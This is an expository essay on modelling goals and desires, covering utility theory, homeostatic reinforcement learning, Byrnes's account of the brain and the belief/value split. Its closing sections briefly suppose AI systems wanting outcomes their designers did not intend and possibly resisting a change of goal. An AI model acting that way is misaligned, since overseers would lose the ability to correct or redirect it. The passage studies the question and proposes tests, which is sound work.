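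I think active inference relabels desires when it scores plans, and slightly changes how they work. The agent that prefers a 90% chance of water is an example of this change. The optimistic version is a more serious attempt to remove desires, but its predictions move the agent only because they persist against the evidence, which beliefs are supposed to follow.

Van de Cruys and colleagues would say that this resistance is a matter of degree. They describe a child for whom seeing herself as a maths whiz is a goal, and who lowers her expectations when she finds that she isn't very good at maths. In their view, something like a goal has turned into something like a belief. But she could accept that she is bad at maths and still want just as much to be good at it, and a single prediction can't represent both the belief and the desire.

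## How should an agent's goals be modelled?

A model of the thirsty child has to explain why she reaches for the cup when she is thirsty and leaves it alone once she has drunk. Decision theorists usually give an agent a fixed set of utilities. Researchers who study learning give it a reward signal and let it learn what leads to reward. Steven Byrnes has proposed a third model, in which innate drives train the brain to evaluate thoughts and plans.

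### A fixed utility function

Suppose drinking is worth 10 to the child and playing with the toy is worth 4. She is 80% sure that the cup holds water, so reaching for it has an expected value of 8, and she chooses it over the toy. Once she has drunk her fill, she turns to the toy, although she can see water left in the cup. In the model, drinking is still worth 10, so it wrongly predicts that she will keep drinking.

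A defender of Becker's thesis can fix this by including the state of her body in the outcomes. Drinking might then be worth 10 when she is short of water and −3 when she is full. This version explains foresight well. Suppose a woman who has just had breakfast packs a bottle of water for a long walk, although she doesn't want a drink. If she has always valued drinking when thirsty, her prediction that she will be thirsty by noon is enough to explain why she packs it.

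The repaired model still leaves out what thirst does. We have to supply a number for every level of dehydration, and the model doesn't explain why the numbers rise as the child becomes more dehydrated or how she came to have them.

### Reward and learned value

In reinforcement learning, an agent doesn't start with a utility for every situation. It receives reward, a signal that tells it how good the present moment is, and from this it builds up learned values, which are estimates of the reward that will follow from each situation. A common rule for updating them is

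V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here *s* is the situation the agent was in, *s′* is the one it moves to, and *r* is the reward it gets on the way. The discount γ makes later reward count for less, and α sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. The part in brackets is the difference between what the agent got, including the future reward it now expects, and what it had expected before.

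Suppose a child sees a cup, picks it up and drinks, and drinking gives her a reward of 3. She is equally thirsty each time. Both values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

| After drinking | Value of seeing the cup | Value of holding the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0 | 1.5 |
| Twice | 0.68 | 2.25 |
| Three times | 1.35 | 2.63 |
| Many times | 2.7 | 3 |

Value spreads backwards from the drink to whatever comes before it. The sight of the cup never gives her any reward, but it ends up with a value of 2.7. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz compares this to the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. Ordering an ice cream has a high learned value because it leads to reward, though only eating it is rewarding. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* explains that such an agent tries to maximise the discounted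 sum of its future rewards, not just the next one.

A learned value can be wrong, as a belief can. If someone secretly empties the cup, holding it still has a value of 3 until the child tries to drink and the value falls. Experience cannot show the reward itself to be mistaken, because the rule takes it as given. But a learned value contains much less than an ordinary belief. A child who had only the numbers in the table would be drawn to the cup without representing that it held water.

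### Drive reduction as reward

The update rule works with any reward, so it doesn't explain why water is rewarding. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, the great majority of reinforcement learning theories don't deal with the bodily origins of reward. We risk circularity if we say that animals seek reward and that reward is whatever animals seek.

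Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, avoid the circle by defining reward in terms of the body. Each bodily variable, such as water or temperature, has an ideal level called its set point. An animal's drive is its distance from the set point, and the reward from a drink is the amount by which the drink reduces the drive:

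reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point for water is 10 and a cup provides 3 units. If the child's level is 4, the cup takes her to 7. Her drive falls from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. If she is already at 10, the cup takes her to 13. Her drive rises from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3. The same water is good for her in one state and bad in the other, and we didn't have to specify a separate utility for each state.

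Plain distance gives an odd result, though. At level 7, the cup takes her exactly to the set point, and the reward is again 3. A slightly thirsty child would get as much out of the cup as a very thirsty one. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the level of one bodily variable and hᵢ* is its set point. If *n* is greater than *m*, and *m* is greater than 1, drive rises faster than distance. With *n* = 4, *m* = 2 and only one variable, drive is the square of the distance.

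| Water level | Reward for 3 units, using distance | Reward for 3 units, using distance squared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 27 |
| 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | −3 | −9 |

This version also explains why one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. If the child at level 4 is also 6 units short of food, the reward for the water falls from 27 to about 14. The formula also makes her cautious, because three units of water for certain are worth 27 to her, while an even chance of six units or none is worth 18.

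Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted rewards also minimises its discounted distance from the set point. The discounting is essential. Suppose the child at level 4 can drink 6 units now, or play in the sun until she is at level 1 and then drink 9. Using plain distance, her undiscounted rewards add up to 6 either way, because playing first loses 3 and then gains 9. She would therefore have no reason to avoid dangerous thirst as long as she drank eventually. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, drinking now is still worth 6, but playing first is worth only −3 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1.

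Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, had trouble explaining why animals act before they have any deficit. In one experiment, researchers injected animals with alcohol each day after a distinctive cue. On the first day, the animals' body temperature fell sharply, but over eight days they learned to counteract this. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin can explain why the animals warmed themselves when they weren't cold. In their model, an animal values each response by its effects over the following 24 hours, and warming up early prevented a larger deviation from normal temperature later.

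Another experiment shows that reward can't simply be the reduction of a bodily deficit. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouths of one group and straight to the stomachs of the other. Only the first group took up pecking the yellow key. Yet when researchers varied how much water went by each route, the animals stopped once they had taken in a certain total, regardless of the route. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain estimates from taste and feel how much a drink will reduce the drive, and treats this estimate as the reward. The animal can't taste water that goes straight to its stomach, so it doesn't expect that water to reduce the drive. Saccharin is attractive because its taste leads the animal to expect calories that saccharin doesn't contain.

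People also eat cake when they are full. To allow for this, Keramati and Gutkin add an extra term to the reward for very tasty food. If cake takes someone 3 units past her set point but the extra term is 4, the reward is 1 and she keeps eating. This may be right, but it means that some reward isn't drive reduction. Also, unless we can measure the extra term independently, we can choose it to fit whatever she does. The theory also explains the cup much better than the toy, since it is hard to say what set point a child approaches by playing.

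It is also unclear whether the theory can explain all the experiments on rats. In its basic version, an animal learns the value of an action separately for each bodily state. As Dickinson and Balleine claim, a rat that has never drunk while thirsty would then have no reason to press a lever for water the first time it is thirsty. But the rats that had never lacked salt should not have gone straight to the salt lever either. In another version, the animal learns what each action delivers and calculates how much this would reduce its present drive. This explains the salt experiment if evolution gave rats an estimate of how a salty taste affects the body, but it makes incentive learning hard to explain. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory with an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the state of the body.

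### Byrnes's account of the brain

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part made up mostly of innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks all human goals ultimately come from the innate circuits, though often in ways nobody has traced.

Genes can build a circuit that responds to a sweet taste, but not one that responds to the thought of phoning a bakery, because that thought takes a different form in every brain. Byrnes suggests that the brain solves this problem with hundreds or thousands of learned predictors. Each one takes the current thought and predicts a particular signal, such as a sweet taste, salivation or valence. Innate circuits respond to these predictions and to information about states such as hunger and pain. If the resulting valence is positive, the thought persists and can control action. If it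 is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another.

His example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that he ate once and has wanted ever since.

1. Before he tastes the cake, his cortex has already learned a model of the world by predicting what he will see, hear and feel. The model includes the idea of himself eating the cake. He doesn't need reward to learn it, because the world shows him whether his predictions were right.
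2. He takes a bite. Signals from his tongue go to the cortex and also to the brainstem, where innate circuits react strongly to the taste.
3. His predictors had expected only a mild reaction, even if he would have said beforehand that the cake would be delicious. The innate circuits send back a correction, and the predictors adjust.
4. From then on, the thought of eating the cake has positive valence. Thoughts that tend to lead to it also gain some. Idly musing about cake has a little, a workable plan to get some has more, and lifting the fork has the most.
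5. Thoughts with higher valence replace thoughts with lower valence, so he moves from musing to making a plan, and from the plan to phoning the bakery.

In step 4, value spreads backwards much as it does under the update rule, but it attaches to thoughts, so he can evaluate a plan he has never carried out. He can also have mixed feelings about the plan. If he feels sick when he phones to order a cake for next week, a predictor signals that the call will lead to eating, and the innate circuits make the call unpleasant. He may phone anyway because the plan still has enough valence, or because he likes to think of himself as someone with foresight.

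On this account, the child's first drinks while thirsty train her predictors to treat drinking as good, and her innate circuits can overrule them when she is full. The salt rats had learned a bad valence for the lever, but another predictor signalled that salt was coming, and because their bodies were short of salt, the innate circuits overruled the bad valence. Byrnes thinks rodents rely on valence alone for actions whose results are more than a few seconds away. That could explain why a change in the body immediately alters a rat's response to a cue but doesn't always alter a learned action. But the explanation only works if the action's result takes more than a few seconds to arrive, and a lever may deliver food sooner than that.

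Byrnes says that his account isn't the consensus in neuroscience and that he has no rigorous model of planning. One reader pointed out that a vivid daydream about cake brings eating to mind much more strongly than looking for a cash machine does, although looking for the machine is more likely to get him the cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell a daydream from a workable plan, so some signal in the cortex must distinguish them, and the predictors can learn early in life that plans lead to more reward than daydreams. This is plausible, but it doesn't identify the signal.

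The essay *social agency* raises a more basic objection. Its author thinks most long-term planning consists of routines copied from other people, which survive because people who followed them did well. The author enjoys cake too, but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead, and suspects that Byrnes picked up the habit from others. The cake arrives a week after the call, so it is hard to see how reward could teach anyone to phone. School leavers who look at colleges may likewise be doing what people around them do at that age, not working out how to achieve their long-term goals.

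Byrnes has a good reply to the point about the delay. Once someone tells him that bakeries take orders and he believes it, he can connect the call with the cake and find the idea of calling appealing right away, so he doesn't need a reward a week later to reinforce the call. He can accept that he learned about ordering from other people without accepting that the plan is only a routine. One test is what he does when the bakery is closed. Someone who was planning to get cake would try another bakery or look up a recipe, while someone with only a routine would be stuck. *Social agency* concedes that people sometimes plan in this way, as when someone imagines a dream job and works backwards from it. Even if the plan is borrowed, the objection doesn't explain why he wants the cake, which Byrnes traces to the first bite.

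### Why divide an agent into beliefs and values?

In Byrnes's account, the learned model of the world resembles a set of beliefs and the innate circuits resemble drives. The predictors are harder to classify because they learn from their mistakes, as beliefs should, but also help determine which plan the agent carries out, as desires do.

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* why human preferences should divide into beliefs and values at all. If we wanted to help someone by working out what she would choose if she knew more, we would correct her false beliefs but leave her values alone. Treating the two differently is harder to justify if the line between them is partly an accident.

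Part of his question is why people's preferences satisfy Independence, a condition that expected utility theory needs. Independence requires that what someone wants to happen if a coin lands heads doesn't depend on what would happen if it landed tails. Suppose a boy would rather let a coin flip decide between an apple and an orange than be certain of getting either one. He wants an apple on heads if tails would bring an orange, and an orange on heads if tails would bring an apple. No assignment of utilities to the fruits can produce both preferences. The active inference agent that preferred a 90% chance of water to certain water violates Independence too. One commenter replied to Dai that people don't satisfy the condition either.

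We also need to explain why we describe preferences with one probability function and one utility function, when two probability functions would do. Suppose the child thinks she is equally likely to reach for the cup or the toy, and is 80% sure that the cup is full. A drink is worth 10 to her, an empty cup 0 and the toy 4.

| | Probability | Probability × utility | Second probability |
|---|---|---|---|
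| Reaches for the cup and it is full | 0.4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Reaches for the cup and it is empty | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches for the toy | 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |

To get the last column, we divide each product by their total, which is 6. We can then rank her options by dividing the second probability by the first. The cup scores 0.67 ÷ 0.5 = 1.33 and the toy scores 0.33 ÷ 0.5 = 0.67, so the cup comes out twice as good, as it does with expected utility (8 against 4). We can also blend the two probability functions, and then neither resembles her beliefs.

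Dai tentatively answers that a separate utility function saves work. When the child learns that the cup is empty, both probability functions have to change, but her utility function can stay the same because a drink is still worth 10 to her. The separation also helps people share information. If her brother differs from her only in what he values, he can tell her that the cup is empty and she can simply believe him. These are good reasons for evolution to favour a separation, but they don't show how far brains achieve it.

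Other commenters on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* argued about a dog that someone burns with a poker whenever it barks. One thought the dog still values avoiding pain and has learned that barking leads to it. Another thought the punishment might just weaken the connections that make the dog bark, in which case we could call the change one of belief or of value. Some cases do seem to have a definite answer, such as the rats that pressed a lever less after retasting sugar, but a habit that doesn't change in this way may have no separate belief and value parts.

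### Do values change with understanding?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has defended a stronger version, which says that building an intelligent agent with one goal is no harder than building one with another, unless the goal itself is harder to pursue. He asks us to imagine aliens who pay us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We could easily work out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way.

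Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that all agents come to share the same goals as they become more intelligent. According to her obliqueness thesis, agents don't tend to divide into values that stay fixed and beliefs that converge on the truth. Some parts of an agent change as it thinks more, but don't converge on a single point.

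One of Taylor's arguments is that people can state their values only in terms of what they think exists. Someone who cares about his own survival may assume that this means keeping the same atoms. If he learns from physics that atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, he has to decide what he cares about now, and his old value doesn't determine the answer. Taylor also points to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Some statements can never be proved or disproved. The method keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit its other beliefs, so they aren't fixed as values are supposed to be, but different starting points can lead to different final probabilities.

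Dai replied that there might be a general method for carrying values over from an old picture of the world to a new one. Taylor had studied the problem for some time without finding a satisfactory solution, but he thought this was very weak evidence that none exists. Dai's reply leaves open the possibility of cleanly separating values from beliefs, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so. Taylor's argument also applies to some desires more than others. For example, learning that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen is unlikely to affect how thirsty the child is.

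The AI company Conjecture argues in *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023) that people in particular lack a clean split between beliefs and values. The usual model assumes this split and explains each bias as noise, and Conjecture sees the number of corrections it needs as a reason to doubt it. Suppose a man has an idea for a tool and a colleague asks whether anyone needs it. He resists because the idea mixes claims about what would be useful with his liking for it and his pride that it is his. With effort he can separate the claims from his pride and weigh the criticism, but only for that one decision.

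A defender of the usual model can say that two things can affect each other and still be distinct. We describe wishful thinking as a desire distorting a belief, which we couldn't do if there were no difference between them. The man managed to separate his claims from his pride, which also suggests that the two were distinct. But Conjecture is right that we shouldn't assume they were separate before he made the effort. He may not have had any definite estimate of the tool's usefulness until his colleague asked.

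Aronowitz finds values in the way an agent divides up the possibilities. Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist who sees nothing wrong with eating meat and dairy together. But when she plans dinner, she still asks herself "Meat or dairy?", which leads her to different meals than "Spicy or mild?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because she still partly values her old way of life even though her feelings and explicit judgements are secular.

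Evidence suggests that how people divide things up doesn't just follow from what they currently want. When native speakers of French and German watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, the French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction. French tends to use a new verb at such points, while German often doesn't. Aronowitz also argues that redrawing all our divisions whenever our values changed would take too much effort, so some can still reflect our old values.

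One can object that these divisions affect what people do without being values. French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction. If Masha ate a cheeseburger by accident and felt no regret, it would be more natural to say that she had kept a habit of thought than that she partly valued avoiding cheeseburgers. Aronowitz would reply that we then have to say Masha should change her habit, when it might be better for her to reconsider her explicit values. Aronowitz imagines Zaid, who picks up his brother's habit of noticing what is good for birds and thereby gains some reason to care about them. But the habit could help him notice a reason without being a value.

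Even so, her examples show that to predict what an agent will do, we need to know which options it considers, as well as its probabilities and utilities. Another of her characters, Hamza, cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single with double panes and picks the double, which are slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but it doesn't occur to him to compare coated windows with uncoated ones. He chooses badly even though his beliefs and explicit values are fine.

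### Wanting as behaviour

If we can't always find separate beliefs and values inside an agent, we could define wanting by what the agent does. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

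By this definition, a one-year-old wants a cup of water if she points at it when she can't reach it, then pulls the tablecloth when pointing fails. We don't have to decide whether she has a concept of water or a belief about her thirst. The definition has to apply to her at a particular time, since she may ignore the cup an hour later. It also covers more than we would usually call wanting. Her kidneys keep the water in her body near a certain level despite heat, exercise and salty food, but they don't want anything in the sense that she does.

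Soares thinks an agent that succeeds at long and difficult tasks will almost inevitably want things in this sense, because obstacles keep coming up and the agent has to keep returning to its target. It might not want what its designers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people want good food, warmth and friends, and many use birth control.

A chess program is a difficult case for Soares's definition. It wins whatever moves its opponent makes, but it does nothing if someone tips over the board. One can say that it wants to win only within the game, so the definition has to specify a range of obstacles. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised another problem. A system might be very good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" and just as good when we ask about Y. It can find a way round any obstacle, but it has no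 target of its own. If we connect it to something that carries out its answers, the combined system pursues X, and we can redirect it by changing the question. Under Soares's definition, the combined system wants X, but the definition doesn't cover how long it will go on wanting X or whether it would resist a change.

Soares wrote in 2023 that language models were poor at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting things, and that these were more or less the same fact. In 2026, *social agency* noted that they pursue coherent goals through complicated programming tasks, and attributed this to their imitating human plans and to training that reinforces the right ones. If such a model also ranked outcomes consistently, however we worded the question, we could fit utilities to its answers and predict its later choices. But the same answers could come from something like a desire, from imitation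 of what people say, or from an estimate of which answer its trainers would approve of.

Researchers can change a rat's bodily need for salt without changing its evidence about the lever, then watch what it does. A language model has no bodily needs to change, so consistent answers can't show that a drive produces them. This doesn't rule out desires, because people have many desires that no bodily need triggers. A more informative test would be to put obstacles in the model's way, change its instructions, and see which outcomes it still works towards.
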